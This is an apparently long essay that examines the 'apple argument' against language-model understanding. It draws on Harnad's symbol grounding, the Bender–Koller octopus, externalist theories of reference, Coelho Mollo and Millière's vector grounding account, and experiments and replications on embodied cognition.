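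To identify something as a horse, and not as a mule or a donkey, the system has to ignore most of the differences between one view of a horse and another. It can't do this with icons alone, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. It needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the invariant features that reliably separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them. Evolution may have given us detectors for some of these features, but we have to learn to detect most of them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could do this learning by guessing the names of icons, receiving corrections and adjusting the weight it gives each feature.

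A system that can name horses and stripes in this way can also combine the names:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who had seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could recognise one at first sight if told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. The word "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Harnad thinks names begin to mean something only when a system can combine them into statements like this one. An icon of a horse does not mean "horse" by itself, any more than a camera image does, and a device that merely responded "horse" to every horse would have only "an inert taxonomy".

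A child might ground "apple" as follows. Apples produce patterns in her eyes, nose and mouth and on her skin, and her icons of these patterns let her notice that this apple is redder or sourer than the last one. She also calls some pears, tomatoes and red rubber balls apples until somebody corrects her. She gradually learns which features set apples apart, perhaps the dimple around the stalk, the smell and the crunch. Colour is a poor guide, since some apples are green. Once she can reliably identify apples, she can learn "orchard" and "cider" from descriptions, without having visited an orchard or drunk cider.

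A child could also learn "apple" at that later stage. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) gives "a round, red fruit" as a sample dictionary definition, and a child who could already identify fruit, round things and red things could learn the word from it. Harnad claims only that some set of words needs direct grounding, not that "horse" or any other particular word does.

### How many words need grounding

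To find out how large that set has to be, Harnad and his colleagues turned the dictionary into a graph. Each word is a node, and an arrow runs from one word to another if the first appears in the definition of the second. Words such as "the" and "if" don't count, because they don't name anything. Here is a dictionary of eight words:

| Word | Definition | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|
| apple | a round, red fruit | round, red, fruit |
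| ball | something round | round |
| cherry | a red fruit | red, fruit |
| fruit | what is on a tree | tree |
| orchard | apple trees | apple, tree |
| red | like a cherry | cherry |
| round | like a ball | ball |
| tree | what has fruit on it | fruit |

A reader who knows none of these words can't learn any of them from the dictionary. If she looks up "red", she finds "cherry", and if she looks up "cherry", she finds "red" again. "Fruit" and "tree" form another circle, and so do "round" and "ball". If someone shows her what "red", "fruit" and "round" mean, she can then learn "apple", "ball", "cherry" and "tree" from their definitions, and after those "orchard". She needs at least three starting words, one from each circle, because the circles share no words. Either word in a circle will do, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 smallest sets of starting words. None of them contains "apple", which is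 not part of any circle.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) proved that a set of words is enough to define all the others exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle. If a reader knows no word in some circle, definitions alone can't teach her any of them. If she knows at least one word in every circle, the words she doesn't know form no circle among themselves, so she fully understands the definition of at least one of them. She learns that word and repeats the step until she knows them all. Mathematicians call a set that includes a word from every circle a feedback vertex set, and no known method quickly finds the smallest one for every large graph.

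In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) searched four English dictionaries for the smallest sets of words from which all the others can be defined. They began by repeatedly removing every word that no remaining definition used. In the toy dictionary, this removes "orchard" and then "apple". They call the remaining words the kernel, which contains all the smallest sets.

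| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In every dictionary, about 1.5% of the words or slightly fewer were enough to define all the rest. For WordNet and Merriam-Webster, several days of computing produced defining sets that were only close to the smallest possible.

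A real learner would probably need more. The researchers ignored grammar and used only the first meaning of each word, a restriction that *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) also points out. Definitions are also only approximate, since "a round, red fruit" fits a cherry as well as an apple. The smallest sets come partly from the core of the kernel, a large group of words that all help to define one another. People learn these core words early and use them often, but the words are on average less concrete than the rest of the kernel, so the smallest sets are not simply lists of things to see and touch. The calculation therefore shows how few words would be enough, but not which ones people actually learn through their senses.

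Still, the result changes what the apple argument has to claim. On Harnad's theory, its first premise is false, because a person can learn "apple" from words she already understands. A more defensible premise is that understanding anything requires experience of enough things to ground a base set of words. This version is as strong as the original against a text-only model, which has no experience of anything. It is weaker against a multimodal model. If pictures can ground "round", "red" and "fruit", a definition can supply "apple", so a critic has to say which words in the base set can't be grounded by pictures and how many others depend on them. But as Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues note, no definition can teach a word for a new sensation, such as the smell of acetic acid, and the taste of an apple may be another example.

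The graph also rests on the assumption that someone learning from text has only definitions, whereas language models learn from how people use words in an enormous number of sentences. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) discusses Søgaard's suggestion that words whose meanings are closely connected in our minds are also close together in a model's vector space. If the whole pattern of relations among words matches the pattern of relations among things, text may contain more clues to meaning than a dictionary does. In his footnote about Chinese literature, Harnad denies that more text could help, but he gives no separate argument there.

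### Passing in text and passing in a body

Harnad distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, T2 and T3. T2 is the familiar typed conversation, extended over a lifetime. To pass T3, a machine must also do what people can do with the things its words refer to. A machine that passed T3 could talk about apples, and also find one in a fruit bowl, peel it and notice if it has gone soft.

Harnad thinks Searle's thought experiment works only against T2, the text-only Turing test. Any suitable computer can run a given program, so Searle can run it himself and report that he understands nothing. But working through a robot's calculations doesn't make Searle the whole robot, because he isn't doing its sensing and moving, so he can't report that the whole robot understands nothing. This is a better answer to Searle than just adding a camera, but it depends on treating the sensors and motors as part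 of what understands.

In *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad tells the model that it lacks grounding "completely, not partially". Like a dictionary, it can define a new word for a user who knows the words in the definition. But the definition doesn't ground the new word for the model, because none of the words in it were grounded for the model either. Harnad is surprised by what the model can do and says that nobody understands how it does it. He tentatively suggests that language on such a vast scale has regularities of its own that partly make up for the missing connection to the world. He still held this view in mid-2026. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, he says that language models "cheat" by using the words of countless people whose own words are grounded.

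Harnad's verdict is hard to reconcile with parts of his 1990 paper. There he confined the grounding problem to symbol systems and listed freedom from it as an advantage of neural networks, which include language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models face a new form of the problem, since the connection between the world and vectors computed from text is no more obvious than the connection between the world and symbols. Their argument supports Harnad's verdict for text-only models. But in 1990 he also proposed that a network could ground names by learning which ones go with which sensory images, and training on captioned photographs looks a lot like that. He left motor skills out of the proposal, though he expected them to matter just as much. A multimodal model may be far from passing T3, but it seems partly grounded by the standards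 of the 1990 paper.

### Grounding without feeling

Harnad doesn't think that grounding guarantees understanding. In his view, understanding a sentence involves both being able to use it and the feeling of understanding it. Searle in the Chinese room lacks that feeling for Chinese. A T3 robot would have all the abilities, but no test could show that it had the feeling. Harnad had already written in 1990 that passing a test of these abilities would not guarantee "subjective meaning", though it was as close as we could hope to get.

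Harnad holds that chatbots lack both grounding and feeling, and that a robot might have grounding without feeling. He admits that he can't explain why feeling should be necessary. A full account of how people do everything they do seems to leave no causal role for feeling, which is a large part of what makes consciousness so hard to explain. In the 2026 exchange, Harnad says he is as confident that language models don't feel as he is that people do. He says this confidence comes from empathy, not from an argument, and grants that empathy can be wrong.

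He is more open to machine understanding than Searle was. In a post in French on the same blog, he argues that the Chinese room counts only against the idea that thinking is nothing but computation. He writes that a robot could still learn meanings by interacting with the world, and that Searle went too far in concluding that a machine would need the causal powers of a brain.

### Whether a sensor reaches the apple

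Some critics doubt that sensors solve the problem. Suppose a robot says "apple" when it sees one. Its camera and network turn light from the apple into a vector, and the vector triggers the word. The word is then linked to another representation inside the robot, and we can ask what makes the vector about apples, just as we asked about the word. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that several authors think the grounding problem affects other representations as well as symbols, and Harnad says that an icon doesn't mean the thing it copies.

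Harnad argues that the link from apples to icons is purely causal, so nobody has to interpret it. Apples cause the patterns in a robot's camera, and the robot's past dealings with apples have shaped its apple detector. But a wax apple can cause the same pattern. The causal account has to explain why the robot has then mistaken wax for an apple, rather than correctly detected something that looks like an apple.

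Harnad discusses a similar case from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People name a shiny yellow metal "gold" and later discover that fool's gold looks the same. Harnad says that even if every sample so far had been fool's gold, "gold" would still have been the right word for what people were trying to pick out. If so, the samples' sensory features can't have determined what the word referred to.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish two kinds of grounding. Sensorimotor grounding links a concept to a system's own representations of sensing and acting. Referential grounding is whatever makes a word or internal state be about a particular thing in the world. They argue that a system can have referential grounding without a camera or a body, so a text-only model could refer to apples even though it can't sort them. They also argue that a camera and a body don't guarantee referential grounding,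 since a robot could sort apples perfectly without its internal states referring to apples.

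## Whether a model's words refer to things in the world

When a text-only model writes "Apples float", the sentence looks like a claim about apples, but it may be only a string of marks that becomes a claim when somebody reads it. The best-known argument that it is only marks uses a story about an octopus.

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

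The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how to improve it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't try the design, though it might still fool A by replying that it's a cool idea. Later a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus couldn't give her any useful help, and that A would notice the deception if she survived.

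Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to requests like the one about the catapult. The story's prediction that a system which knows only the patterns of language will fail when asked about something new in the physical world has therefore not held up. The octopus was at a disadvantage because it had overheard only two people, while a language model's training text includes a great deal about levers, rope and bears. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the story, the castaways may never notice the switch.

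The story also makes a claim about meaning, which good answers don't refute. Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on paper, pixels or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what the speaker intends to communicate. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
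2. A language model's training text contains only form.
3. A system can't learn a relation if it only ever encounters one side of it.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning from its training text.

The argument doesn't cover models that also train on images, because their data is not form alone.

In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) reject the idea behind step 3, arguing that we can know about things without direct contact with them. Once we know something, we can use it as evidence for something else, whether we learned it by looking or by reading. People have written down an immense amount of knowledge, so a system that learns from writing could acquire some of it. But a sentence is evidence only for someone who can already understand it, and Bender and Koller deny that the octopus can. Gomes and Shyam's argument therefore needs an explanation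 of how the octopus's "coconut" could be about coconuts.

### Words with a history

Many philosophers are externalists, meaning they think that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as how other people use the word and where it came from. Hilary Putnam illustrated this view in the 1970s with his own ignorance of trees. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of both was the same, a large deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because he was deferring to people who could tell the difference, which means relying on their knowledge to settle what the word referred to. Most of us defer in the same way when we talk about electrons.

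Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Napoleon's parents gave him a name, people who knew him passed it on to others, and a chain of such uses reaches a child in a history lesson today. The child refers to Napoleon even if most of what she believes about him is wrong. Kripke noted that many people have heard only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic. Kripke also noted that Richard Dedekind had discovered them earlier. If "Peano" referred to whoever fitted that description, these people would be talking about Dedekind. It seems more natural to say they are talking about Peano and are mistaken.

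Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts. In his example, a patient tells his doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction rather than replying that he was using "arthritis" in his own sense. Burge concludes that the patient had a false belief about arthritis all along, even though he didn't fully know what arthritis was.

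Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to language models. They argue that each string in a training text has a history of people using it to refer to things. Putnam had imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail doesn't depict Churchill, because nothing connects the ant to him. A language model that produces the name "Churchill" is connected to him, since it produces the name only because people wrote about him. By the same reasoning, the octopus's "coconut" refers to coconuts because the word comes from the castaways. According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Koch (2025) makes a more detailed argument of this kind, based on Kripke. Koch holds that models can inherit reference from their training data at least for proper names and for paradigm terms, whose reference people fix with samples, plausibly including "apple".

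Step 3 of Bender and Koller's argument looks doubtful, because Putnam referred to elms when he used the word "elm" even though he had never learned to connect it with elms in particular.

### The aardvark and the library

However, Kripke also required that whoever picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives his name to a pet aardvark is not using the name to refer to the emperor. A model that has no intentions can't meet this condition, so its words might have the right history without the model referring to anything.

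A defender of models can answer that the condition is easy to meet. A child who picks up the word "elm" doesn't decide to use it as her parents do. Giving a word a new use, as with the aardvark, takes a decision, but continuing the old use may not. Training also pushes a model towards using words as people do in its training texts. But preserving the way people use words isn't enough for reference, since a photocopier does that even more faithfully and doesn't refer to anything.

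In 2024 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked whether language models are more like libraries or librarians. A biography of Napoleon contains words that refer to him because its author referred to him, but the library that holds the book doesn't refer to anyone. A model's sentences might get their meaning in the same way, from the texts the model was trained on. Most of those sentences are new, but a new sentence can still get its meaning from earlier texts.

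Lederman and Mahowald see a bigger problem in new names for new things. Suppose an apple grower describes a seedling to a chatbot, which suggests calling it "Harrow Blush" and uses that name for the rest of the conversation. No earlier author used the name for this tree, so the model can't have borrowed the name's reference. Lederman and Mahowald observe that such cases would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions, and that on some theories of mind a system has these whenever they explain its behaviour well. A sceptic could say instead that the grower, not the model, makes the name refer to the tree by describing the tree and accepting the name.

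Externalism therefore makes a good case that the words a model produces refer to things, but it is harder to establish that the model itself refers to anything. A proponent of the apple argument can grant that the sentence "Apples float" is about apples and still compare the model to a library, which contains sentences about things but does not itself refer to them.

### Five meanings of "grounding"

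Coelho Mollo and Millière take a different route. They put intentions aside and ask whether the vectors inside a model are about anything even when nobody interprets them. People who say that a model needs "grounding" may have any of five things in mind:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example for "apple" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | Actual apples |
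| Sensorimotor | A concept and the system's representations of sensing and acting | The remembered taste, the movement of biting |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Fruit", "orchard", "ripe" |
| Communicative | The ways in which two speakers use a word | Agreeing whether crab apples count |
| Epistemic | An expression and a store of knowledge | An entry in a database of fruit varieties |

They argue that only referential grounding can answer the question, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations. A remembered taste has to be the taste of apples, and a database entry has to be about apples, before either can help. Two speakers can agree on how to use a word only if their own thoughts already have some content. Relational grounding may be enough for a few words such as "and", whose meaning is arguably just their role in reasoning, but not for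 "apple".

### How an internal state can be about apples

Their account of referential grounding comes from philosophical theories of how brain states can be about the world. It has two conditions.

The information condition requires an internal state to carry information about the thing it represents. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Some neurons in the visual cortex become active when an edge is in view, so their activity carries information about edges. But every effect carries some information about its cause, so if this condition were enough, nearly everything would represent something. The system also has to use the information, as the brain does when it works out the shapes of objects from their edges.

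The selection condition requires the state to have the function of carrying that information, and this function comes from the state's history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, which is why hearts still exist. Edge-detecting neurons have the function of detecting edges because ancestors with such neurons saw better. Learning can also give states functions within a single lifetime, by keeping the states that lead to success.

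The selection condition explains how a representation can be wrong. When a drawing makes us see an edge where there is none, the neurons fail to do what evolution selected them for, much as a heart fails when it stops pumping. The condition also answers the problem of the wax apple. If learning kept a robot's apple detector because it found apples, then the detector is about apples, and its response to wax is an error. Without such a history, we would have no reason to say that it detects apples rather than anything apple-shaped.

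### From human feedback to facts

A text-only model has never received light from an apple, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think it meets the information condition indirectly. Apples affect people, people write about them, and the text affects the model. They compare the model to most people, who have never been near enriched uranium but whose thoughts are still about it because of a chain of reports. They also note that language mirrors the world in its structure as well as its content. For instance, we tend to describe events in the order they happened.

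The selection condition is harder to meet. The immediate task in training is to predict the next token, and success depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore base their main argument on what developers do afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model gives several answers to the same question and people rank them. Developers train a second network to predict the rankings, then adjust the model so that this network scores its answers higher.

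Suppose the judges rank answers only by how true they are. An internal state that carries information about whether apples float will help the model produce answers the judges prefer, so training tends to keep it. The state is there partly because of how it relates to real apples, and this gives it the function of tracking them. If the model later says that apples sink, it misrepresents apples. The state can be about apples without being right every time. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, but their alarm is still about predators.

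The weak point of this argument is that judges reward what they believe to be true. If most of them shared a mistake about apples, training would reinforce it. One could then say that the model's states have the function of tracking what judges approve of. The argument is strongest where judges check the facts before they rank the answers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière limit it to subjects in which training emphasised accuracy.

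They argue more tentatively that prediction alone can sometimes produce referential grounding. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a network that represents the situation itself can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises wordings, and training favours efficiency. The network that learned Othello from lists of moves did represent the board and use it to predict moves. But Othello has fixed pieces and strict rules, unlike ordinary talk about fruit, so they expect prediction alone to produce grounding only in limited areas.

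### Why a body is neither needed nor enough

If this is right, a system doesn't need a body to refer to things, because a text-only model with the right training can meet both conditions.

Giving a model a body isn't enough to make its words refer to things in the world either. Google's SayCan system (2022) used a language model to plan a robot's actions. When someone asks for an apple, the model breaks the request into steps such as finding the apple and picking it up, and separate software moves the robot. Google didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded. The robot could pick up a hundred apples without changing anything in the model, so the model's states are still about whatever they were about before it was connected to the robot.

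Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding images doesn't guarantee reference, because a model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. That conclusion seems sound, but their case against CLIP, the network that matches photographs with captions, is weak. They call it a poor candidate for referential grounding because its training gives it no function that involves the world. But whether "a photograph of an apple" is the right caption depends on what was in front of the camera, and a person who writes a caption is judging that, much as a person who ranks answers judges whether they are true. And if predicting Othello moves can make a network represent the board, matching captions could make one represent apples.

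Having a body can still help a model's words refer to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer robot systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the robot's sense of its own position, and records of its movements. Training keeps some of these systems' internal states because those states help the robot act successfully. If training kept a state because it helped a gripper close around apples, we would have a more direct reason to say that state is about apples than we have for anything in SayCan's language model.

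### Borrowed grounding

Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé are less generous. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, they argue that language models don't solve the grounding problem and instead get around it by using content that people have already grounded. They compare two ways of arriving at claims about the world. A person with a question can consult reliable texts and interpret them. Or she can put the question to a model and interpret its output. A model's answer is sound if

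P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is the user's situation, including what she knows and wants to find out. P_AI(h) is the set of claims she takes from the model's output, and P_human(h) is the set of claims an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable texts. If a model's answer implies that apples grow underground, which no reliable text supports, that claim is in P_AI(h) but not in P_human(h), and Floridi and his co-authors count it as a hallucination. Their diagram has an arrow for people's experience of the world but none for the model, whose output becomes a claim about the world only when the user interprets it.

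Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, agrees that models learn from text about the world rather than from the world itself, but objects to the word "circumvent". In his view, the models are cheating by using the text as an enormous set of crib notes.

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that models get their connection to the world from people. They deny that this makes the connection unreal, since a person who has read about uranium also got her connection to it from other people. They distinguish how a state came to have meaning from whether it has any meaning without an interpreter. The missing arrow in the diagram bears on how a model's states get their meaning, but it doesn't show that they have none.

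The main disagreement is over whether a system can borrow the reference of all its words. The person who reads about uranium has seen metal and felt heat, and she understands the reports partly through such experiences. On Harnad's theory, descriptions can ground new words only for someone who has grounded some words directly, as with his dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that models differ substantially from humans in depending completely on other people's contact with the world. But a chain of uses that leads back to Napoleon doesn't depend on what a speaker has seen of other things. Someone's experience of metal may help her understand a report about uranium, but it isn't obvious why it should affect whether she refers to uranium.

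Rhee takes a position between these two. He accepts that models can inherit reference through language but thinks that talk of words "hooking onto" objects makes it sound too simple. Since we can't look inside other people to see what their words are attached to, we judge whether someone is referring to Paris by how she uses the name, whether she distinguishes the French city from the one in Texas, what she infers, and how she responds to correction. Rhee calls this pattern a referential profile. Human profiles also include perceptions, memories and feelings, which models lack. But our profiles leave traces in the way we write, and training turns these traces into numerical relations inside a model, so the model can distinguish apple the fruit from Apple the company. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language, but he denies that this amounts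 to human reference or to understanding.

This account explains what inherited reference does inside a model, which a history of use alone does not. Rhee cites research that found features inside models corresponding to particular people, places and things, but he calls this evidence indirect. A profile also consists largely of relations between words, which are not enough for reference by Coelho Mollo and Millière's standards. To refer to apples, it needs the history that leads back to them, because a system that had learned from stories about an imaginary fruit could have an equally rich profile that refers to nothing.

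Some critics reject this whole way of explaining meaning. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but holds that grounding is something living organisms achieve and that language can supply only concepts about it. That would rule out robots as well as chatbots, no matter how many objects the robots handled.

### Referring without understanding

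Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything. They point out that a neuron in the visual cortex can represent an edge without understanding edges. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on their blog post, notes that engineers also choose the internal states of a simple industrial controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a steady temperature, because those states guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for meaning, then even a device this simple has meaningful internal states. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this result because they never claimed that meaning brings understanding with it.

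Their account also leaves open whether a model's internal states match our concepts. They suggest that the content of these states may be partly "alien", because training rewards things other than what matters to people. A model could have a state that tracks a category close to apples but with different boundaries, perhaps ones that help it predict recipes. The word "apple" in its output would still have its public meaning, as "arthritis" did for Burge's patient.

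This weakens one version of the apple argument. If understanding apples requires a suitable causal connection to them, writing by people who have eaten apples may provide it, so a model's lack of sensory contact doesn't by itself show that "apple" means nothing in its output. But externalism allows speakers to refer to things they know little about, so it can't show that a model understands much about apples. Putnam referred to elms as successfully as any botanist when he said "elm", even though he couldn't recognize one.

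## Whether human concepts are built from sensing and acting

Putnam could talk about elms without being able to recognise one, but most people's idea of an apple includes much that they learned by seeing, holding and eating apples. If you ask someone whether a Granny Smith is darker than a lime, they will probably picture both before they answer. Many psychologists think that this picturing, or unconscious brain activity much like it, is part of the concept. On their view, thinking of an apple partly consists of re-running the seeing, biting and tasting of one. If they are right, premise 1 of the apple argument has some scientific support, at least for humans.

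### Perceptual symbols

*Perceptual symbol systems* (Barsalou, 1999) gives the most detailed version of this view. Barsalou, a psychologist, thinks the brain stores part of the perceptual state itself and later reactivates it, using much the same neural systems as perception. He rejects the idea that the brain translates what it perceives into a separate code, which he calls amodal because it belongs to none of the senses. In such a code, the symbol for an apple would resemble an apple no more than the word "apple" does.

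Suppose a child eating an apple attends to its colour. Her brain stores a record of activity in the neurons that respond to that colour, while mostly ignoring the apple's shape and the table behind it. Barsalou calls this record a perceptual symbol. As her attention moves, she stores other records, of the smooth skin, the crunch, the sour taste and the movement of her jaw. Barsalou also counts records of inner states as perceptual, such as hunger or the act of comparing two things.

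Records from many apples gradually combine in her memory into what Barsalou calls a simulator. When no apple is around, the simulator can produce a sketchy re-run, or simulation, of one. The simulation can be different each time, such as a green apple on a branch or a brown slice on a plate. Barsalou identifies the concept of an apple with this simulator. In his view, someone adequately understands a kind of thing once they can simulate it about as well as their culture expects.

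Unlike a photograph, which also stores part of a scene, a simulator classifies things. When the child sees something in a bowl and her apple simulator produces a simulation that fits it, she has in effect judged that it is an apple. The simulation also includes a core and pips, so she expects to find them inside. She can combine simulators to imagine an apple on top of a cloud, and other people can use words to guide what she imagines.

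Barsalou's main argument against amodal symbols is that they would be redundant. To connect an amodal symbol to apples, its defenders usually link it to stored memories of how apples look and taste. But if those memories can already support recognition and inference, the brain doesn't need the symbol.

Lawrence Barsalou's perceptual symbols are patterns of neural activity that may or may not come with conscious experience. He suggests that people who report no mental imagery may be simulating unconsciously. His theory therefore ties concepts to the senses and the body more than to felt experience, although he allows that a symbol may need consciousness when it first forms.

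In a strong version of the theory, every concept consists entirely of re-used states of sensing, acting and introspection. Barsalou's position is close to this. In a weak version, some concepts consist partly of such states. Even in the weak version, the states must be part of the concept and not just occur while people think.

### Reading "kick" in a brain scanner

If Barsalou is right, reading a word for an action should activate parts of the brain that help perform it. Different areas of the motor cortex, which controls movement, serve the face, arms and legs, so researchers can check whether the matching area responds.

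Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller (2004), in *Somatotopic Representation of Action Words in Human Motor and Premotor Cortex*, scanned 14 people while they silently read 50 words each for face, arm and leg actions, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The researchers also scanned them moving their tongues, fingers and feet. Leg words activated areas that overlapped with those for moving a foot, and arm words activated areas that overlapped with those for moving a finger. The volunteers didn't know the purpose of the experiment and had been told to keep still, so they were probably not preparing to move.

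Face words activated an area next to the one for tongue movements, but the two did not overlap. Hauk and colleagues suggest this is because many of the words, including "bite" and "chew", involve the jaw more than the tongue. They couldn't ask people to bite or chew in the scanner, because the movement would have spoiled the images. The experiment therefore offers the weakest evidence for the words most relevant to eating an apple.

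Later work has broadly supported the finding. *Brain correlates of action word memory revealed by fMRI* (2022) had 17 people hold arm and leg words in memory. The two kinds of word again produced different patterns of brain activity, but only in regions further forward than those found in the earlier reading studies.

### Handing Art the pen

The best-known behavioural evidence came from Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak in 2002. They asked people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. For example, "Art handed you the pen" describes a movement towards the reader, while "You handed Art the pen" describes one away. In the first experiment, the 35 participants answered faster when their own movement matched the one in the sentence, which psychologists call the action-sentence compatibility effect. The effect was 155 milliseconds,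 and the average response time was about 1,766 milliseconds. Glenberg and Kaschak concluded that understanding the sentence involved simulating the action, which made a similar movement easier to start.

Other researchers reported similar effects, but some couldn't find it. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, organised a much larger test in 18 laboratories. Glenberg took part as well, so both of the effect's discoverers helped to test it. Before collecting data, the team announced that it would treat any effect under 50 milliseconds as negligible. After exclusions, 1,278 people had listened to 40 sensible sentences and 40 scrambled ones, such as "Art the pen handed you". They held down a central button during each sentence and released it to answer if the sentence made sense. These are the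 average times to release the button among native English speakers:

| Sentence | Answer towards the body | Answer away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| "Art handed you the pen" | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| "You handed Art the pen" | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

The times for the two matching combinations add up to 3,870 milliseconds (1,928 + 1,942), and so do the times for the two mismatching ones (1,929 + 1,941). No laboratory found a statistically significant effect.

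*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (2023), a consensus paper, argues that the average obscures two clusters found in almost every laboratory, one of people who were faster when the movements matched and one of people who were slower. The paper points to the complicated procedure as a possible cause. This could be right, but Glenberg and Kaschak's explanation predicted only that people would be faster. Supporters of that explanation would have to predict who will be slower and then test the prediction. Even a reliable effect might not involve the meaning of the whole sentence. *Sentence-based mental simulations* (2022) points out that many of the sentences end in phrases such as "to you", which could make a movement easier by themselves.

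Morey and colleagues say that their result undermines only one source of evidence for simulation. In another common experiment, people read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky and then see a picture of an eagle. They usually recognise it faster if its wings are spread. The psychologist Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, reports replicating an experiment of this kind on the shape and orientation of objects. But he knew of no behavioural evidence that readers simulate smells, and he cites one failed attempt to find some. This is a serious gap for a theory of how people think about things with a smell, such as apples.

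### Part of understanding or a by-product

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) gives another explanation for the eagle experiment. An amodal system could also record that a flying eagle has its wings spread, and this information would make a matching picture easier to recognise. The result shows that readers work out the eagle's shape, but not what kind of representation they use.

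In 2008 the psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza raised a similar objection to the evidence from brain scans. A reader might understand "kick" with an amodal concept before activity spreads to the leg area. Trott compares this activity to a car's exhaust fumes, which the engine always produces but does not need. Some researchers have tried to answer the objection by measuring when the motor areas become active. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Activation in Motor and Language Areas* (2023) describes a study in which motor activity began before the brain's processing of meaning and continued alongside it. Early activity makes it less likely that readers understand the word and then choose to imagine the action. But activity can spread quickly between connected areas, so timing alone can't show that understanding depends on motor activity.

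Mahon and Caramazza think that amodal concepts exchange information with sensory and motor systems, and that a concept cut off from those systems would be isolated or impoverished. If so, a person who had never encountered an apple could still have the concept, but it would lack much of what other people's concepts include.

To find out whether understanding depends on simulation, researchers need to see what happens when simulation fails. Ostarek and Bottini set out three possibilities: simulation may be strictly necessary for understanding, it may help without being necessary, or it may contribute nothing.

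Some studies of brain damage suggest that sensory and motor areas of the brain help people process words. In a 2003 study that Trott describes, people with damage to the right frontal lobe and problems with movement made more mistakes with action verbs such as "kick", while people with damage to visual areas made more mistakes with nouns such as "tree". However, the task was only to tell real words from invented ones, which requires much less than understanding them. *An investigation of semantic similarity judgments about action and non-action verbs* (2013) describes two studies of comprehension with conflicting results. Among 34 people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, shrinkage of the motor cortex was associated with poorer understanding of action verbs but not of nouns for objects. Among 27 people who had had strokes, many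 of whom had damage to motor areas, damage to the area for a particular body part was not associated with special difficulty in matching words to pictures of that part's actions.

People with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, often have trouble with verbs. *Predictive language comprehension in Parkinson's disease* (2023) cites evidence that their problems with attention and planning may explain this. In one study, those who did worst at producing verbs also did worse on tests of working memory and task switching.

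Experiments on healthy people avoid some of these problems, because researchers can decide who receives which treatment. In one from 2005 that Trott describes, magnetic pulses to the arm area of the motor cortex made people recognise arm words faster than leg words, and pulses to the leg area did the reverse. In an experiment from 2013, tapping with the hands made it harder to remember arm words, and tapping with the feet made it harder to remember leg words. These results count against the view that motor activity is only a by-product of understanding words. But they show changes in how fast people recognise words and how well they remember them, not a loss of understanding.

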